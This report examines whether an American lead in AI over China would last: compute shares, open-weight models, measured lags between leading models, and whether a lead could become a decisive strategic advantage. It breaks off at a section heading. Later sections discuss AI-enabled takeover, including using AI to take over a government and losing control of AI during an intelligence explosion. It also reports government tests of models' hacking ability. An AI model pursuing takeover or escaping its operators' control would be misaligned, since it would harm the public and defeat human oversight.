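# Whether a lead in AI would last, and whether chips and electric power tie it to particular countries

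## What it means to lead in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, prove theorems and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few American companies build the most capable systems, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The governments of both countries treat which one leads as a question of national power.

People disagree about how much it matters who is ahead in AI. A company or country that gets ahead might stay ahead, or its rivals might catch up within a year. The chips and electricity that AI needs might tie a lead to particular countries. A weaker side might also beat a stronger system by steering it into situations where it fails. Judging these possibilities takes some knowledge of how companies build AI systems, what the systems use, and what people mean by "leading".

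### How companies build and run a frontier system

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Nobody outside the laboratories can see all of it, because companies keep some of their strongest models private. The *public frontier* excludes those models, as do nearly all published comparisons.

Most frontier systems are built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. The developer sets these values through *training*. The program predicts the next piece of a text, and the developer checks the prediction against the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the next prediction. The developer repeats this across a large part of everything people have written, then rewards the model in later rounds for correct answers and finished tasks. Anyone who has the file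 of trained weights and enough chips can run the model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used around 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train its Grok 4 model, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same work. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold each year.

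*Inference* means running the finished model. One reply takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but the total rises with the number of users, and an AI agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more than a chatbot that answers a question. A company with twice the chips can run roughly twice as many copies of a model at once.

Laboratories also use computing power for experiments. Before committing to a large training run, researchers test changes to the model's design, data or rewards at a smaller scale, and most of these changes bring no improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, that better algorithms come from experiments and experiments need chips, so clever methods cannot replace chips for long. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes in AI and lobbies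 for limits on Chinese access to chips, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

*Compute* is the common word for the chips, the data centres that house them and the power they draw. Training, inference and experiments all use the same supply, so a chip that is serving customers is not available to train the next model.

The chips are specialised processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and buyers want more than manufacturers can supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Engineers pack them tightly so that they can exchange data quickly. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre and enough for 100 American homes. Air cannot carry away the heat, so liquid runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's data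 centre in Abilene, Texas, to cost $32 billion, take about two years to build, and need as much electricity as the population of Seattle.

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, an owner who bought nothing for seven months would see its share of the total fall by half, so a leader in compute has to keep buying to stay ahead.

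Researchers and data matter too. Anthropic grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, plenty of data and abundant cheap energy, but argues that they are short of chips and the money to buy them. A shortage of chips can also lead to a shortage of researchers. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, observes that Chinese researchers move to American laboratories partly for the pay and partly because they get far more compute there.

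### Open weights

Once a developer has trained a model, it can keep the weights private or publish them. Users of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, send their requests to the company's servers and have no access to the weights. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which also includes the training data and code, so that others can rebuild the model or study how it was made. Few developers release that much. For *The state of open source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

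Anyone trying to catch up can download an open-weight model, run it, adapt it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. But the download doesn't include the method for making the model, so they still need their own research to build the next one. They also need their own chips to run the model for millions of people.

The best models are closed. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score that combines many tests, and open models held the next four.

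### The main actors in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build large models. In China, development is spread across many companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and dozens of others have their own model families. Many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights. Gul thinks this spread across companies is partly a strength, since China could still compete if one of them failed.

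The laboratories depend on chipmakers. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that the industry trains on, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Huawei is the main Chinese chip designer. The Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have energy, land and capital, and they host data centres for American companies.

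At the start of December 2026, an American company leads on each of three measures of AI ability, either Anthropic or OpenAI depending on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of one long-running index on 3 December, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the best of the open-weight models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of Epoch AI's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a newer test that covers eleven fields, from chip design to law, but judges it bad at software engineering.

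### Four things that "lead" can mean

People who talk about an AI race often have different races in mind. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the United States and China, and Anthropic counts four "fronts", one of which is political stability while the economy changes. Four meanings of "lead" matter most to the question of whether a lead would last.

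Leading in AI most often means having **better models**. The *leader* is the actor with the most capable systems, and the *follower* is its nearest rival. Tests can measure this kind of lead, but they cover only some abilities, can disagree about the order, and miss whatever the laboratories have not released. A high rank can also overstate how capable a model is. When Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's office work, none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

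One way to lead in AI is to have more computing power, but the size of the lead depends on what is counted. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates, which give China about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of the Chinese chips are weaker models. The United States has acquired 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022. These shares also depend on whether chips are counted by who owns them or by where they are. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts for the United States by ownership and for the Emirates by location.

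More compute gives a country an advantage even if its AI models are no better than its rivals'. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, treats compute as a labour force. He estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China, so if the two countries had equally good AI, the US could put roughly nine times as many AI workers into its economy and army.

**Wider use in the economy.** A model that few people use adds little to a country's output, however capable it is. Many observers think China has chosen to compete on wider use. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. Gul likewise sees China as more interested in practical applications and in spreading the technology through the economy.

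**Stronger armed forces.** An army gains from AI only after building it into its weapons, planning and training. How long that takes is contested. Anthropic expects a government that controls a new model to field the model's abilities within weeks, and notes that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Kahl and Mitre list the integration of AI into national security organisations as a separate race, which makes sense only if having a good model does not automatically lead to integration. The slow history of military procurement gives some reason to side with them, although armed forces can adopt software faster than ships.

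A country can lead in one of these senses and trail badly in another. The United States has the best models and most of the compute, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks it only 21st in the world for use in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3 per cent of its working-age population using generative AI. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent, though none of the three companies that contest the frontier is Emirati. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the American share rose to 33.0 per cent in the next quarter and the rank stayed at 21st. Microsoft derives these shares from data its own products send back, adjusted for things like internet access and market share, and counts anybody aged 15 to 64 who used such a product in the period. The ranking therefore measures how widely people use AI in each country,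 not how much work the AI does, since someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts as much as an engineer who hands over half the working day to it.

A lead in one sense may still help in the others. Anthropic regards better models as the main driver of the other kinds of lead, since customers and armies both want the best system. But it concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply around the world.

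### Three claims to test

The claim that *a lead lasts* has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the same actor stays in front year after year. In the strong form, the distance grows, perhaps until the leader can dominate everyone else, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. The weak form can be true without the strong one, as when a runner stays three steps ahead for a whole race. Records over several years of how many months the follower trailed help assess both forms. If the delay stays flat or shrinks while the leader outspends everyone, that is evidence against the strong form, at least for the period on record.

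*Chips and electric power fix a lead to a territory.* The case for this claim is that data centres are enormous and cannot move, and Epoch AI expects most of them to be built in the few countries that can supply the power. The case against it is that the finished model is a file that can cross a border in hours. The claim has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that builders of frontier systems have little choice about where to put their data centres. The second is that the host government then controls what the data centres produce. The Gulf states are a natural test of the second part, since the owner and the host are in different countries.

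*Blind spots can cancel a lead.* A *blind spot* is a class of situations in which an otherwise strong system reliably fails. It can cancel a lead only if a weaker side can find it, create one of those situations when it matters, and do so before the stronger side fixes the fault. A collection of silly mistakes would not show this, because every AI system makes some.

### Who relies on which claim

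Policy arguments about AI usually assume one or more of these claims. People who want their country to race assume that being first brings a benefit latecomers cannot undo. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, described a choice between owning AI and letting China and Russia own it, and how his company went on to win government contracts. If followers reliably catch up within months, the benefit of being first is much smaller.

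The case for export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related services abroad, depends on chips tying a lead in AI to particular countries. Anthropic believes that tighter controls, together with a stop to Chinese copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That forecast fails if China can make enough good chips itself, rent them abroad, or do without them.

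Parrack uses the same premise to argue for restraint. He wants the United States to run its frontier research below full speed for safety while still using AI widely. He thinks the country has room to do this because it leads by several years in compute. Its lead in models is only a few months and could vanish overnight if a rival stole the weights. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow down and still keep pace. Parrack and Anthropic want different policies from the US government, but both would be wrong if compute mattered less than they think or were easier to get.

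Neither argument takes much account of blind spots. Parrack thinks the American surplus would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. But if those defenders are copies of one model, they all have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who gets past one can get past the rest in the same way.

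## How far ahead the leader is

Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and Parrack thinks the present lead in models is a few months. But a six-month lead can mean either that the leader had the follower's present abilities six months ago or that the follower needs six more months to reach the leader's, and these two numbers can differ widely.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Gan (2026) separates three quantities in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development. The *capability gap* is the difference between leader and follower on a scale of capability at one moment. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today. Researchers can work out the gap and the lag from test results, but catch-up time is a forecast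 that depends on how fast the follower can progress without a leader advancing ahead of it.

In one of Gan's scenarios, the three measures change in different ways. A follower starts six months behind, and both countries then freeze their AI development for two years but keep installing chips. The capability gap does not change. The calendar lag grows from 6 months to 30, because two years pass without either country's models improving. Catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7, because a follower that broke the freeze after two years would have far more compute to catch up with.

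### Why the last stretch is slow

Gan's follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge and technique from the leader. With F for the leader's capability and B for the follower's, the follower's speed at time t is:

dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − B, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, grows at rate γ as the follower adds chips, and rises with the factor φ(B)/φ(0) as better models make research more productive. The second term is diffusion, through which the follower closes a fixed share δ, about 10.6 per cent, of the remaining gap each month.

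A simpler version assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. If the gap is 100 units and the lag is six months, a follower that keeps pace covers about 16.7 units a month. If 80 per cent of that comes from diffusion, its own research supplies only 3.3 units a month. After the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so its progress slows. It covers the first 50 units in just under four months and needs another eight months for the rest, so it draws level after 12 months, twice the lag.

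The full equation also gives 12 months, with diffusion supplying 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 81 per cent is the share that makes the two consistent. Neither the 12 months nor the 81 per cent is an estimate for China or any other country, so the share is not evidence that Chinese laboratories copy four-fifths of what they know. In the simpler version, with the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 per cent for a lag of four months and 58 per cent for a lag of eight.

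The model is more useful for comparing followers that are equally far behind. Gan keeps the lag at six months and shifts the follower's progress from diffusion to its own research. Catch-up takes 7.6 months when diffusion accounts for 41 per cent of that progress, and 6 months when it accounts for none. A follower that also has the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months, because it covers the same ground with more chips than the leader had at the time.

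If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed v, the gap in the simpler version settles at (v − a)/δ, the width at which diffusion makes up for the follower's slower research. A faster leader gets a wider gap, but the gap still stops growing, so the lead lasts in the weak sense but not the strong one. This result depends on v staying constant. A leader whose research kept speeding up, perhaps because AI was doing more of it, could pull away.

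### Eight months or two

No leader has stopped, so nobody has observed a catch-up time. The published figures are lags and gaps, and they disagree a good deal.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It used a method from the design of school exams, *item response theory*, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

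p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

CAISI estimated the abilities of models and the difficulties of tasks by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, giving each of five fields equal weight. On this scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then plotted the models' abilities against their release dates and compared the American and Chinese trends.

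Each additional 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own report gave a much more flattering picture. By its figures V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The nine benchmarks explain most of the disagreement. These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved:

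| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
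| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

DeepSeek V4 scores about as well as Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, and sometimes better. It falls 14 to 17 points behind on hacking challenges, on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and on PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language. None of those three tests appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI kept PortBench private, and the ARC puzzles are mostly private too, so developers had little chance to train for either test.

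CAISI, a US agency, committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which partly addresses the concern that it picked tests that suit American models. The weighting still matters, since one hacking test counts as much as three mathematics contests combined.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also finds a longer lag on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, it estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models work harder at raising their public scores. If so, the private tests better show how far behind these models are on work they have never seen.

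### From index points to months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also puts many benchmarks on one scale. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months up to the end of 2025. The lag stayed between 4 and 14 months. It was longest in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

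Between January and late May 2026, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and eight index points, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about seven points. The lag for open-weight models is close to the lag for Chinese models because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones are closed.

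The eight-point gap seems inconsistent with the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months.

Part of the difference arises because the frontier advances unevenly. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The best open-weight model at the time, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had come out three days earlier and scores 151.6. The gap was 7.8 points, or 6.6 months at the average rate. But the frontier never stood at 151.6. It stayed at about 150 from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5. Counting from GPT-5 gives a lag of eight and a half months, and counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives five. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the follower, which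 gives the shorter lag.

A larger part comes from how Epoch AI defines "no better". The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these runs. A model can therefore count as having caught up even if the leader is probably better. When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

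The four-month figure therefore measures how recently the leader's advantage was too small to detect with confidence. Six or seven months is the better estimate of how long ago the leader first had the follower's present abilities.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. If the frontier speeds up from 14 points a year to 28 and the follower stays six months behind, the gap doubles from 7 points to 14. That matters if the gap in ability, rather than the lag in time, decides who wins.

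### Gaps of a few per cent

Some well-known comparisons put the two countries almost level. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to The Next Web (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time, which is a small advantage. The percentage gap between the ratings is close to meaningless, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating,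 the formula would still predict the same share of votes for each model, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent.

Votes also measure what people like, and a voter comparing holiday plans learns nothing about which model is better at finding security flaws. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a model's high rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, reports that the US lead over China is shrinking quickly. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives its figures as 9 per cent for May 2026 and 6 per cent for June. By October the gap was 3 per cent, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The evidence was a DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test, compared with 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The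 Bloomberg analyst, Robert Lea, warned that such rankings change.

These scores have a ceiling of 100, and strong models bunch together as they approach it, which can hide large differences between them. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics contest but 34 points behind on PortBench, so a ranking based on the contests alone would have shown the two models as nearly equal. Some of the narrowing that Bloomberg Intelligence reports is surely real, since a model must be good to score 81. But a 3 per cent gap on a test like this is as consistent with a lag of two months as with one of eight.

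### Kimi K3 and the lag in hacking

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and many people took it as a sign that China had caught up. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out the lag in several ways. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the neighbouring American models put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On that same index, comparing the American and Chinese trend lines instead of the nearest models gave 6.1 months. Raschka, with an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, gets 95 days at the release of the weights. All these figures describe one model,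 so the choice of test and method can change the answer by a factor of four or five.

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models at hacking, one of the abilities that governments worry about most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. In another, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

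The institutes called the results preliminary. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on the browser test alone, so it has a wide margin of error. Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models finished it in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3 could already attack a small, badly defended company on its own if someone gave it a way in.

The lag in hacking seemed to be shrinking before that. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the long network attack. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. But it cautioned that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually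 large jumps, which open-weight models might not repeat as quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag at six to seven months in October, when a newer Z.ai model was the best open one.

The British institute estimated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but for work that both models can do, its lower price may matter more than its being some months behind.

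### The newest figures

On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so being American evidently does not put a developer near the frontier.

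When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The other 29 days passed after that release. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so a figure taken on the day of a Chinese release will always make China's position look better than it is.

Some forecasts of the lag have been too short and others too long. Dborin's *Prediction* gave 3 December 2026 as the day when an open-weight model at the frontier would appear, but on that day Raschka found a lag of three months. scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is nearly twice the lag of 6.1 months, much as in Gan's scenario. But scaling01 also puts Mythos Preview about level with the later Claude Fable 5, and on Raschka's index Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable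 5 by early November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. The two indexes differ, so this doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests that the trend line put the Chinese models too far behind.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons cover only the best publicly available models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, but the public couldn't use a model of about the same ability until Fable 5 came out in June, 15 weeks after the staff got Mythos Preview.

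The true lag is the public lag plus the time the leader held back its model, minus the time the follower held back its own. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for 15 weeks before releasing it, and Moonshot had held back Kimi K3.1 Pro for three, the public lag of 64 days would mean a true lag of 148. If both had waited equally long, the true lag would be 64 days. Outsiders rarely know how long either company waited. scaling01 thinks American laboratories test their models for safety more thoroughly, which might add a month to the lag.

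By contrast, a hidden model at the very top widens the capability gap and lengthens catch-up time, since the follower has further to go, but it does not change the lag until the follower comes near its level. Mythos Preview had no score on Epoch AI's index, but scaling01 estimates it at 161, almost two points above GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model that Epoch AI could count at the end of April. Adding it would have widened the gap that spring without changing the lag.

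Secrecy can also make a follower seem to speed up, because the public lag shrinks when the leader starts holding its best models back for longer. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected this was happening and predicted that talk of China catching up would stop once Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Nine weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of a model that matched it on Raschka's index.

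## What would make a lead decisive

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. In an ordinary industry, a lead like that would bring a company some extra profit until its rivals caught up. Some writers think that in AI it could let one country dominate all the others, including those with nuclear weapons.

### A very high bar

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages that would allow "complete world domination". A cautious government could have such an advantage for years without using it.

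A country can be far ahead in AI without meeting this standard, and even a large military edge may not be enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the outcomes it wanted. A future American lead might be big enough to win a war against China, with heavy losses, or to negotiate better terms, but not to dictate them. A market monopoly gives even less power, since a company that sold all the world's AI would still have to obey the governments of the countries where it operated.

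The argument that a lead in AI could become decisive has four steps:

- A lead of months turns into a large gap in capability.
- The gap gives the leader weapons, intelligence or hacking power that its rivals cannot answer.
- The leader can build and use these before its rivals recover.
- The leader is willing to use them, or at least to threaten it.

The argument fails if any step fails, but the steps are connected. A wider gap would produce better weapons, leave rivals less chance to recover and make a takeover easier. So the argument depends largely on how wide a gap can open in a few months.

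### From months to a wide gap

Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The second country trailed the first by roughly 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Today's lag in AI is unremarkable by that standard. Bostrom thinks AI could be different, because progress might speed up sharply once AI does most of the work of improving AI, which is called an intelligence explosion.

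Bostrom gives an example in which one project leads another by six months. Each project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where AI does most of the improving, and only three more to reach AI far beyond human ability. The leader gets there 12 months after it reaches human level. The follower reached human level in month 6, so in month 12 it is still three months short of the point where AI does most of the improving. It is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has become enormous. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the one in front reaches the top and races down the other side while the other is still climbing.

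Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage does not need such a sudden jump. He reasoned that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others could probably have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

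He later withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("soft takeoff" means a gradual speed-up, and DSA is decisive strategic advantage). He had wrongly assumed that a lead would stay the same number of years as progress accelerated. Suppose a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader is three years ahead, with 300 ideas that its rivals lack. A 30-year lead, the kind Kokotajlo considers decisive, would be 3,000 ideas. Progress then becomes ten times faster, at 1,000 ideas a year. If each side uses only its own ideas, the follower stays three years behind, which now means 3,000 ideas, so the lead has become decisive. But if nearly all the new ideas come from public research that both sides read, the leader may have only 400 private ones by then, and the follower can match those in under five months at the new pace.

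On this model, the leader's chances depend on how much of the world's research it does itself and keeps secret. Kokotajlo thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years would probably be doing enough, though he gives no calculation. He also expects spying and leaks to speed up less than research does, which would help the leader. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom he quotes, agrees that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not need to fight the American government if it could use its AI to help take the government over through lobbying and activism.

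In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The leader would need to be many levels ahead, and its rivals could prevent this by stealing its models or attacking its data centres.

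The number of levels in a seven-month lag depends on how fast they come. At one level every two weeks, it would be 15. The objection is therefore strong against people who expect steady progress and weaker against those who expect an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply to the second group that a country that rushed through an intelligence explosion might lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, identify this as the point on which people who expect the first country to dominate disagree with people who expect human extinction. Those who expect dominance assume that the operators can keep control.

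A model that lags only modestly on average can also fail completely at a particular task. In the browser-hacking test, Kimi K3 never took full control, while the best American models did so about half the time. This is some evidence that a small lag doesn't always mean a small difference in power, although a browser is a much easier target than an army.

### From a gap to military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case that AI would bring overwhelming military power. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) compares a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the best human scientists, to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people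 and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, stealth and night sights.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal a little over ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the 20-to-30-year gap in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal only about five years, and for it to equal 20 to 30, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than usual. He thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if it separated roughly human-level AI from AI well beyond that, because the better system might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. But all these figures assume that the lead stays the same length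 as progress accelerates, an assumption Kokotajlo gave up.

The comparison also depends on the opponent. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) concludes from the later Iraq War that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite one. He expects much smaller gains against an advanced army, even one without human-level AI. He also argues that weaker AI would provide many of the benefits of speed, and a follower a few months behind would have that AI too.

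Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose to an unpredictable opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the cleverest possible player wins only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving its enemies about where the main attack would come, but the plan was a gamble. If the French and British generals had seen through the deception sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AI might find the best available plan, but that plan could still fail.

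This argument works best when the two sides have similar weapons. Better technology can give one side a move that the other has no good reply to, and then unpredictability helps much less. In 1991, for example, coalition tank crews could see further in the dark than Iraqi crews, however unpredictably the Iraqis moved.

Weisiger thinks hacking is where AI is most likely to outperform people. He doubts that AI hacking could leave an enemy defenceless, because armed forces keep critical systems off the internet and because Russia has not managed to disable Ukraine by hacking, despite strong reasons to try. But isolated systems can still be attacked, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. And Russia's failure is better evidence of the limits of human hackers than of those of a much better AI. Still, disarming a country would require getting into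 nearly all of its isolated systems at about the same time, which is much harder than getting into one.

### Time to build and use the weapons

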